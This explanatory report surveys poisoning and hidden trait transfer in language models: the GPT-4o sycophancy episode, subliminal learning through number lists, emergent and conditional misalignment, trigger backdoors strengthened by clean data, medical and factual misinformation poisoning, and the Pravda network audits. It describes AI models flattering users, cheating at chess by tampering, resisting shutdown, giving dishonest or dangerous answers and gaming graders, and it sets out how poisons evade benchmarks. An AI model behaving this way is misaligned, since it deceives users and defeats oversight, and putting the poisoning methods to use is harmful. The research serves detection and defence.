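The best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed model involved no attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

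The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI said in its early assessment that each change might have contributed. The effect of the votes alone therefore cannot be determined from this episode.

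OpenAI had earlier used votes to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and this episode suggests that votes can also help to make a deployed model worse. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could have the same effect. The votes came from a huge number of people who tended to prefer the same kind of answer, and agreeable answers were already common enough for users to reward them often. An attacker promoting one false claim would have neither advantage, though they might also face few opposing votes.

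OpenAI's checks before the release failed because of weaknesses that would also help an attacker. The model did well on standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

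## Training data that does not show the behaviour it teaches

In most of the attacks described so far, anyone who read the poisoned examples could see what they taught. The examples for the German backdoor contained German, and the votes for an invented animal described the animal. Other experiments have changed a model with examples that contain no sign of the resulting behaviour. Some of these examples are lists of numbers. Others show one narrow fault or oddity, which spreads to subjects the examples do not cover.

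### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues named the effect mentioned earlier, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, "subliminal learning". In their best-known experiment, the trait was a love of owls and the data were numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure, which most later researchers have followed, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

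The researcher first gives the teacher model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues thousands of short sequences of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt. The researcher then counts how often the student names the teacher's animal as its favourite. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number lists and asked it 50 questions, 100 times each.

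The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training changed all its weights, and 87% of the time when it changed only an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible.

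Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights, and a simplified version for one small training step shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, one step changes the student's weights by

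Δ_student ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

Δ · Δ_student ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to the teacher's change. This holds for any input, including number sequences. A student with different starting weights has a different table of derivatives, so the overlap between its change and the teacher's can be positive or negative.

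The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves but doesn't guarantee that this movement will include a noticeable preference for owls. It also applies only to teachers whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for cases where a prompt gives the teacher its preference. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the animal prompt made to the teacher's activations, and found that training on the number lists the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed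 this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

The steering-vector explanation also predicts which preferences students will not learn. For four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the steering vector never made the model favour the animal, and students did not learn to favour it from number lists. Different models represent the same preference with different vectors, which would explain why a model learns so little from another model's numbers.

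However, a shared base model is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small trials with versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining text, 19% did, with a median gain of only 0.8 points, although one of these students gained 61.1 points.

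Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number occurs. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with a billion weights. In earlier experiments on instruction-tuned models, related replacements removed most of the effect, so the frequencies may matter less in the models people talk to.

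Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect occurs outside adapter training. Nief and colleagues found it strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and absent when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was an artefact of adapters. Feng and colleagues objected that the best learning rate depends on the rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, and full training also produced it if the student was trained on far more lists. Tang and colleagues obtained it with full training too. The effect is therefore not only an artefact of adapters, but adapters do make it much larger, even though developers might expect a method that restricts changes to the model to limit side effects as well. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general shift toward the teacher's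 preference may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments.

Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on context has held up better. They trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same system prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. With an empty system prompt the figure was 13.0%, close to the original model's 8.9%, and with Qwen's usual system prompt it was 0.9%. A tester who used a different system prompt from the one in the training data could easily have missed the change.

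Traits more complex than a harmless fondness for wolves can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with it. Students trained on that teacher's numbers attempted this in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

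These two students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which reveal more than the text alone. In a third experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the probabilities acquired part of this skill, while one trained on the text learned only the answer format. Text was enough for letter counting, where training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The traits can also appear in images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences and used it to interpret prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's animal more often.

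The need for a shared base model is a small obstacle to an attacker. Anyone can download an open-weight model, give the copy a trait and publish its outputs as a dataset for others who use the same base.

### Broad traits from narrow examples

A model can learn more than its training examples contain, even when the examples are easy to understand. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's 1838 *Birds of America* that have since gone out of use. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when it discussed other subjects. No teacher model wrote these answers, so shared weights between teacher and student cannot explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the names mostly occur in old books, so training can make them more probable either by adjusting each name separately or by shifting the whole model toward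 that kind of text.

Emergent misalignment is a more serious case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect from wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones and are also harder for a reviewer to spot, which helps an attacker. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it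 is not simply a loss of safety training.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. One responded most strongly to pretraining passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Amplifying this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens a bad character and its other habits, because such a character is more likely to give bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open-weight models to web documents about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang,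 Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions.

Emergent misalignment also takes far more poisoned examples than a simple backdoor. In training sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw it when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure. They never varied the size of the training set, so their results do not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The bad-character feature was already more active with 5% poisoned data, although the model still passed every misalignment test.

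About 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0.1%, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that clean data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, no more than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, the figure rose to 25.0%, and a model trained on only 20% insecure code still reached 22.3%. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, some misalignment of this kind remained even after training on a further 10,000 harmless conversations.

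In a second experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing prompt's resemblance to the bad examples was enough to act as a trigger, although nobody had designed one.

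Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets that teach a behaviour they do not show. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that arose by accident, a set of business-skills examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 that was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 more ordinary-looking datasets, each with about 150 examples, that made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Of these datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tried. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

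Reading the data did not help much in predicting its effect. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to choose which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing.

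### Clean data that strengthens poison

In the insecure-code experiments, clean data limited the situations in which the poison took effect, but it made the poison far stronger in the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues, described earlier. They call this strengthening effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The main experiment used subliminal learning. The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A filter kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers and removed those containing numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. The student, trained on the filtered lists, then answered ten everyday questions, such as a request for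 a short story, with Michael's name, other names and no name in the prompt.

A student that trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. To test whether the extra training steps explained this, they trained another student on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it still never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. The effect does not depend on repetition, because a student that trained only once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists reached 84.0%.

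Deleting the names from all the training prompts eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where more than 90% of answers had been in German.

They found the same pattern in three experiments that did not involve subliminal learning:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples alone | With matching clean data | Same model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers after number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
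| 19th-century answers after old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers after cheating on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Patched digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B. With Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, the rate of 19th-century answers reached 77.3%. These rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century in a related set of runs, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. The others contained scattered archaic details, but these also appeared only after Michael's name, so the backdoor is real even if the percentages exaggerate its strength.

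The poisoned examples in the misalignment experiment showed an assistant cheating on small tasks, for instance by stuffing a definition with keywords because the user had said they would score it by keyword density. Each began with a system prompt that asked the model only to satisfy the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" so that a model will link cheating to the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

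Every training set in this experiment had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth (194) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. A differently worded prompt that did not mention grading also raised the rate, to 9.5%. The increase is smaller than in the other experiments, and part of it comes from reporting each run at its worst point in training, though that choice adds only about one percentage point for students trained on clean data alone.

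For the image classifier, the researchers added a small white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training set also contained unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. They then put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the size of the training set did not cause the rise.

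The results for the digits 0 to 4 help explain why. Without clean digits in its training data, the network classified 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7s, because it had linked the wrong label to the digits' shapes. Adding the clean digits broke that link and left the patch as the only feature that went with the label.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues describe this reasoning with a small statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, such as the name Michael. The student has to divide the trait between them. Let θ be the full strength of the trait, t the part that the student attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger. In the average case, training minimises

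n_p (θ − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which contain both features and show the whole trait. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task without the trait. The factor q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. Their effect is like adding examples without the trait, a of them containing the task and c containing the trigger. The value of a is assumed to be much smaller than c, because a request for a list of numbers affects the network far more than a single name does, so linking the trait to the task takes a much smaller change in the weights than linking it to the name.

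At the minimum, the trait divides into three parts: g for the trigger, t for the task and a remainder that the student does not learn. Their sizes are in the ratio

trigger : task : not learned = 1 : c/(a + q n_c) : c/n_p

An everyday question contains the name but not the number task, so only the trigger's part can affect the answer. As a share of the whole trait, that part is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

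The term c/n_p is large when there are few poisoned examples. The term c/(a + q n_c) is large when there is little evidence that the task alone does not produce the trait, and clean data reduces it. With a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, the trait divides as follows:

| Clean examples | Task | Not learned | Trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 21% | 69% |
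| 100,000 | 1% | 23% | 76% |

Without clean data, c/a is 30 and c/n_p is 0.3, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Almost all of the trait goes to the number task and does not show in conversation. Raising n_p to 100,000 barely raises L, because c/a is still 30. Adding 100,000 clean examples instead reduces the 30 to 0.015, so L = 1/1.315, or about 0.76. This is close to the measured 72%, but the match means little, because Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration and L is not a percentage of answers.

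The formula also limits L to at most 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500, which agrees with the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. If q is 0.1, getting the same result takes ten times as much clean data, and if q is 0, clean data has no effect.

Measurements inside two students support the idea. Clarke and colleagues calculated how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to speak German would move them. The instruction itself shifted the original model's activations by 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small and partly independent of the name, at 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while for other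 names the activations moved nearly at right angles to the German direction.

### When clean data has no effect or weakens poison

Whether clean data strengthens poison depends on what the clean examples have in common with the poisoned ones. Clean examples that share neither the task nor the trigger usually make little difference. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean text hardly changed the number of poisoned documents needed. In the German experiment, the student never answered in German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists. The line between related and unrelated data is not sharp, though. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, perhaps because they resembled the small tasks in the poisoned examples, while the rate with mathematics problems was 6.0%.

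Clean examples weaken poisoning when they show the same context as the poisoned examples but without the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues on subliminal learning without a trigger. In that work, the student acquired almost none of the biased teacher's preference when a quarter of the number lists came from a teacher with no preference. The clean and poisoned lists answered the same kind of prompt, and no name distinguished them.

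As mentioned earlier, too much clean data weakens the effect, but how much depends on the number of poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists and training batches of 128 examples, two student models answered in German 10% and 24% of the time when there were 25,000 clean lists. With 200,000 clean lists, there was only about one poisoned list for every three batches, and the rates fell to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

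Some poisoned data causes misalignment without being mixed with clean data. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, it became misaligned on every kind of prompt. They then marked the poisoned examples with a meaningless tag and added 30,000 ordinary instructions. The model gave misaligned answers to 39% to 44% of prompts with the tag and to at most 3.6% of prompts without it. The ordinary instructions confined the misalignment to prompts containing a tag that an ordinary tester would never type.

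The regression model does not explain several results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone will do almost nothing, however many there are, yet 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data made Gemma answer Michael in German 76% of the time. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds will strengthen the backdoor. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists produced misaligned answers to 70% of prompts from Michael, while 150,000 of each produced only 26%. The model has no batches, so it cannot explain why diluting the poison too far weakens its effect. It also omits the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gemma learned the German backdoor with the usual optimiser, AdamW, but not with plain gradient descent at any of three learning rates.

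Taken literally, the model would also rule out ordinary subliminal learning, in which training on number lists without a trigger changes a student's answers to everyday questions. The model could still hold if the system prompt acts as the trigger. Nief and colleagues found that the preference largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing, as one would expect if the student had tied the trait to that prompt.

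Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, nearly always with adapters and mostly with Michael as the trigger. They did not test pretraining. If the effect also occurs in larger models, checking each source of training data separately could miss poison that becomes active only when the sources are combined. The effect could also occur without an attacker. Some developers train one student model on the outputs of several specialised teacher models. If the teacher for one subject has an unwanted trait, that subject could act as the trigger and the other teachers' outputs as the clean data. The student would then show the trait only when users asked about that subject.

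## What poisoning does to factual accuracy

The best-known study of how poisoned data affects a model's factual accuracy comes from medicine.

### False medical articles in a training corpus

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much misinformation it takes to change what a model says about health. They used the Pile, an open training corpus, and chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the corpus's documents mentioned these 60 topics, according to TechSpot. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field. Models trained on the altered copies gave more false answers about the chosen topics and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

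The researchers then tested smaller amounts of poison, using misinformation about vaccines. When it made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report. At 0.001%, the figure was still above 7%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the rate for an unpoisoned model. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a more useful comparison from the study, in which replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. Carew, a clinician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038 for this result. That is fairly weak support for the study's most famous number, because a difference at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time if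 the poison had no effect.

The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow in proportion to the corpus, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a rare trigger needs about the same number of documents at any corpus size. The assumption is reasonable for vaccines, since a larger corpus would also contain more accurate text about them. The researchers did not test the estimate by poisoning Llama 2. They trained models on altered copies of the Pile, although a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital where they work, lists Llama 2 and GPT-4 among the targets.

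The false articles were also added directly to the corpus. NYU Langone describes how an attacker might instead hide a fabricated study in the invisible code of a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. The 0.001% figure does not account for pages that would be lost when developers extract and filter the text.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that the researchers tried, so the damage was selective. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the claim in Tangermann's article that with this much poison "the entire thing falls apart". Neither changing the prompt nor instruction tuning removed the damage.

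The researchers therefore built a check on the model's output. A program picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relations between them with a knowledge graph, a database of validated links such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%, according to *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025). F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content caught (R) and the share of flagged content that was really harmful (P), so the second figure follows from the other two:

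P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The proportion would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half the test material was harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable material. At that rate, if only 1% of the material in daily use were harmful, about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. However, the check works on any model, whatever caused the error.

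Carew's main criticism is that the study used only one training dataset. The closest later experiment poisoned fine-tuning data instead of a pretraining corpus, so it is not a replication. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4 and several open models on patient notes paired with harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

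This attack needed far more poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew, and for unnecessary CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Yang, Jin and colleagues report that poisoning did not markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks. Their GPT-4o scores support this for the attack that recommended unnecessary scans, but not for the other two. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model scored 69.9% after training on the poisoned vaccine answers and 73.6% after training on clean ones. On PubMedQA, which draws its questions from the medical literature, it scored 61.2% after the drug attack and 67.7% after the matching clean training. The standard errors are about 0.7 points for each MedMCQA score and 1.5 for each PubMedQA score, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

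### Why an average score hides a targeted error

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and 20 of them concern the poisoned subject. If the poisoned model newly gets 80% of those wrong, it makes 16 extra mistakes, and its score changes by

fall in score = (20 / 10,000) × 0.80 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points

A model that scored 80.00% before would now score 79.84%. The standard error of such a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points, so two clean models could easily differ by more than this 0.16-point drop.

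The developer would see the change by scoring the same answers separately for each subject. If the 10,000 questions covered 500 subjects with 20 questions each, the poisoned subject's score would fall by 80 points while the others stayed roughly the same. This works only if the test includes the poisoned subject. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of how models pick up clinical information, therefore calls for targeted evaluations of unsupported medical claims.

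In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about national capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another on true statements in the same positions. On MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions, the copy trained on false statements scored 0.31 points below the other, with a 95% interval from 0.86 points below to 0.24 above. That interval is too wide to detect a fall of 0.16 points.

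Both copies, however, scored about four points or more below the original model. The poisoned copy scored 4.39 points below it, and most of that loss came from the further training itself. A developer who compared only those two models might have blamed the false capitals. In a second pair of models, trained on statements about the spleen, the poisoned model scored 8.0 points below the original but only 0.2 points below its matched counterpart.

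### One direct question is not enough

Tian and Rizoiu checked whether the answer a model trained on a false capital gives when asked for the capital predicts how it behaves in a game that depends on the same fact. In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed program picks the city that best fits the answers. The program can correct for any single wrong answer. The training data never mentioned the game.

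They tested eight models after training on 1,000 statements about each capital. Four of the results were:

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true and false training | Game accuracy, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
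| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |

A direct question therefore greatly overstated how often the false fact would decide the outcome. The program's error correction explains only part of the gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

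Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it picked the false capital only about 10 points more often, so many of its new errors were other cities. Counting only the attacker's chosen answer would miss more than half of the accuracy loss. A third city can be the best overall fit when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

Direct questions can also understate the effect of poisoning. With 500 statements per capital, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice changed to the false capital. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about 3 boards. In the 15 cases, training had made the false capital much more probable, but still slightly less probable than the true one.

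The wording of a question also affects how a poisoned model answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) taught a model that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. It gave the false answer to direct and true-or-false questions, but when asked for a plain yes or no, or for an answer in a fixed data format, it often produced malformed output instead. The false answers carried over only imperfectly to other languages. A thorough test would therefore ask about the same fact in several wordings and languages, let the model write freely, include tasks that depend on the fact, and repeat all of this on a comparable clean model.

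### Rare subjects, known facts, triggers and general damage

"Less accurate" can describe several quite different changes, and they do not cost an attacker the same amount of data.

| Kind of error | Models | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an obscure or invented subject | Zephyr-7B | 200 of 2,000 preference examples | Stated in 93% of open-ended answers |
| Well-documented fact overwritten | Eight models, 0.5 to 48 billion weights | 1,000 statements per fact, in further training | False answer preferred in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions |
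| Well-documented subject distorted | Models trained on the Pile | 1 million of 100 billion tokens | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| Errors only after a trigger | Several open models | 5% of preference pairs | Truthfulness scores down 2 to 20 points |
| General damage | Small models | Random text, as a share of all data | Perplexity rises with the share |

The first row is the control experiment by Hillel and colleagues, on subjects where little clean text competed with the false claims.

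Known facts should be harder to corrupt, and in pretraining they probably are. In the second row, however, a developer continues training a finished model on new text. The training data no longer includes the documents from which the model first learned about Paris, so only what remains in the weights from earlier training counteracts the false statements.

Churina and colleagues varied the proportion of false statements in this kind of training. Their data contained only statements about 52 subjects, so their percentages are shares of the text about each fact, not of an ordinary corpus. When 10% of the statements were false, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when at least 90% were false, over 55% of the time. Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version.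 With an even split, the models therefore gave true and false answers at fairly similar rates, roughly as expected from the mixture argument.

A less expected result was that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones. Facts that these models had seen often in pretraining were evidently no better protected once the training data stopped including true statements. Companies that regularly update a model on new web text may therefore need to include some of the old, reliable text in each update.

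These experiments used invented falsehoods, but real misinformation often distorts something true. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and that 24 of them had been charged with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of a small training set, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that did not mention arson.

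Models that no longer gave the inflated figure of 183 still said that police had arrested people for arson. Misleading wording about arrests led models to make this claim even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. A fact-checker who tested only the figure would have missed the error. The sample is small and results varied considerably between runs, from 2 to 8 false assertions in every 12 answers, but every run was worse than every control.

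There is less evidence that a trigger can switch on particular false facts. The trigger phrases of Souly and colleagues produced gibberish or German, which doesn't show that a trigger can produce a believable falsehood. The fourth row comes from *PoisonBench*, whose attack aimed to make answers worse in general, not to plant a particular falsehood. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the share of bad text, so in a large corpus it takes more bad text to cause than any other kind of error.

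### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

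A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It tested them on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and they repeated the stories in 33% of answers, according to The Decoder. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming in their own small audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Their Al Jazeera opinion article, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, put the rate of false claims at 5%. Only 8% of the answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them.

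Larger audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a separate Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five leading models 6,000 questions about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were drawn from propaganda, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions.

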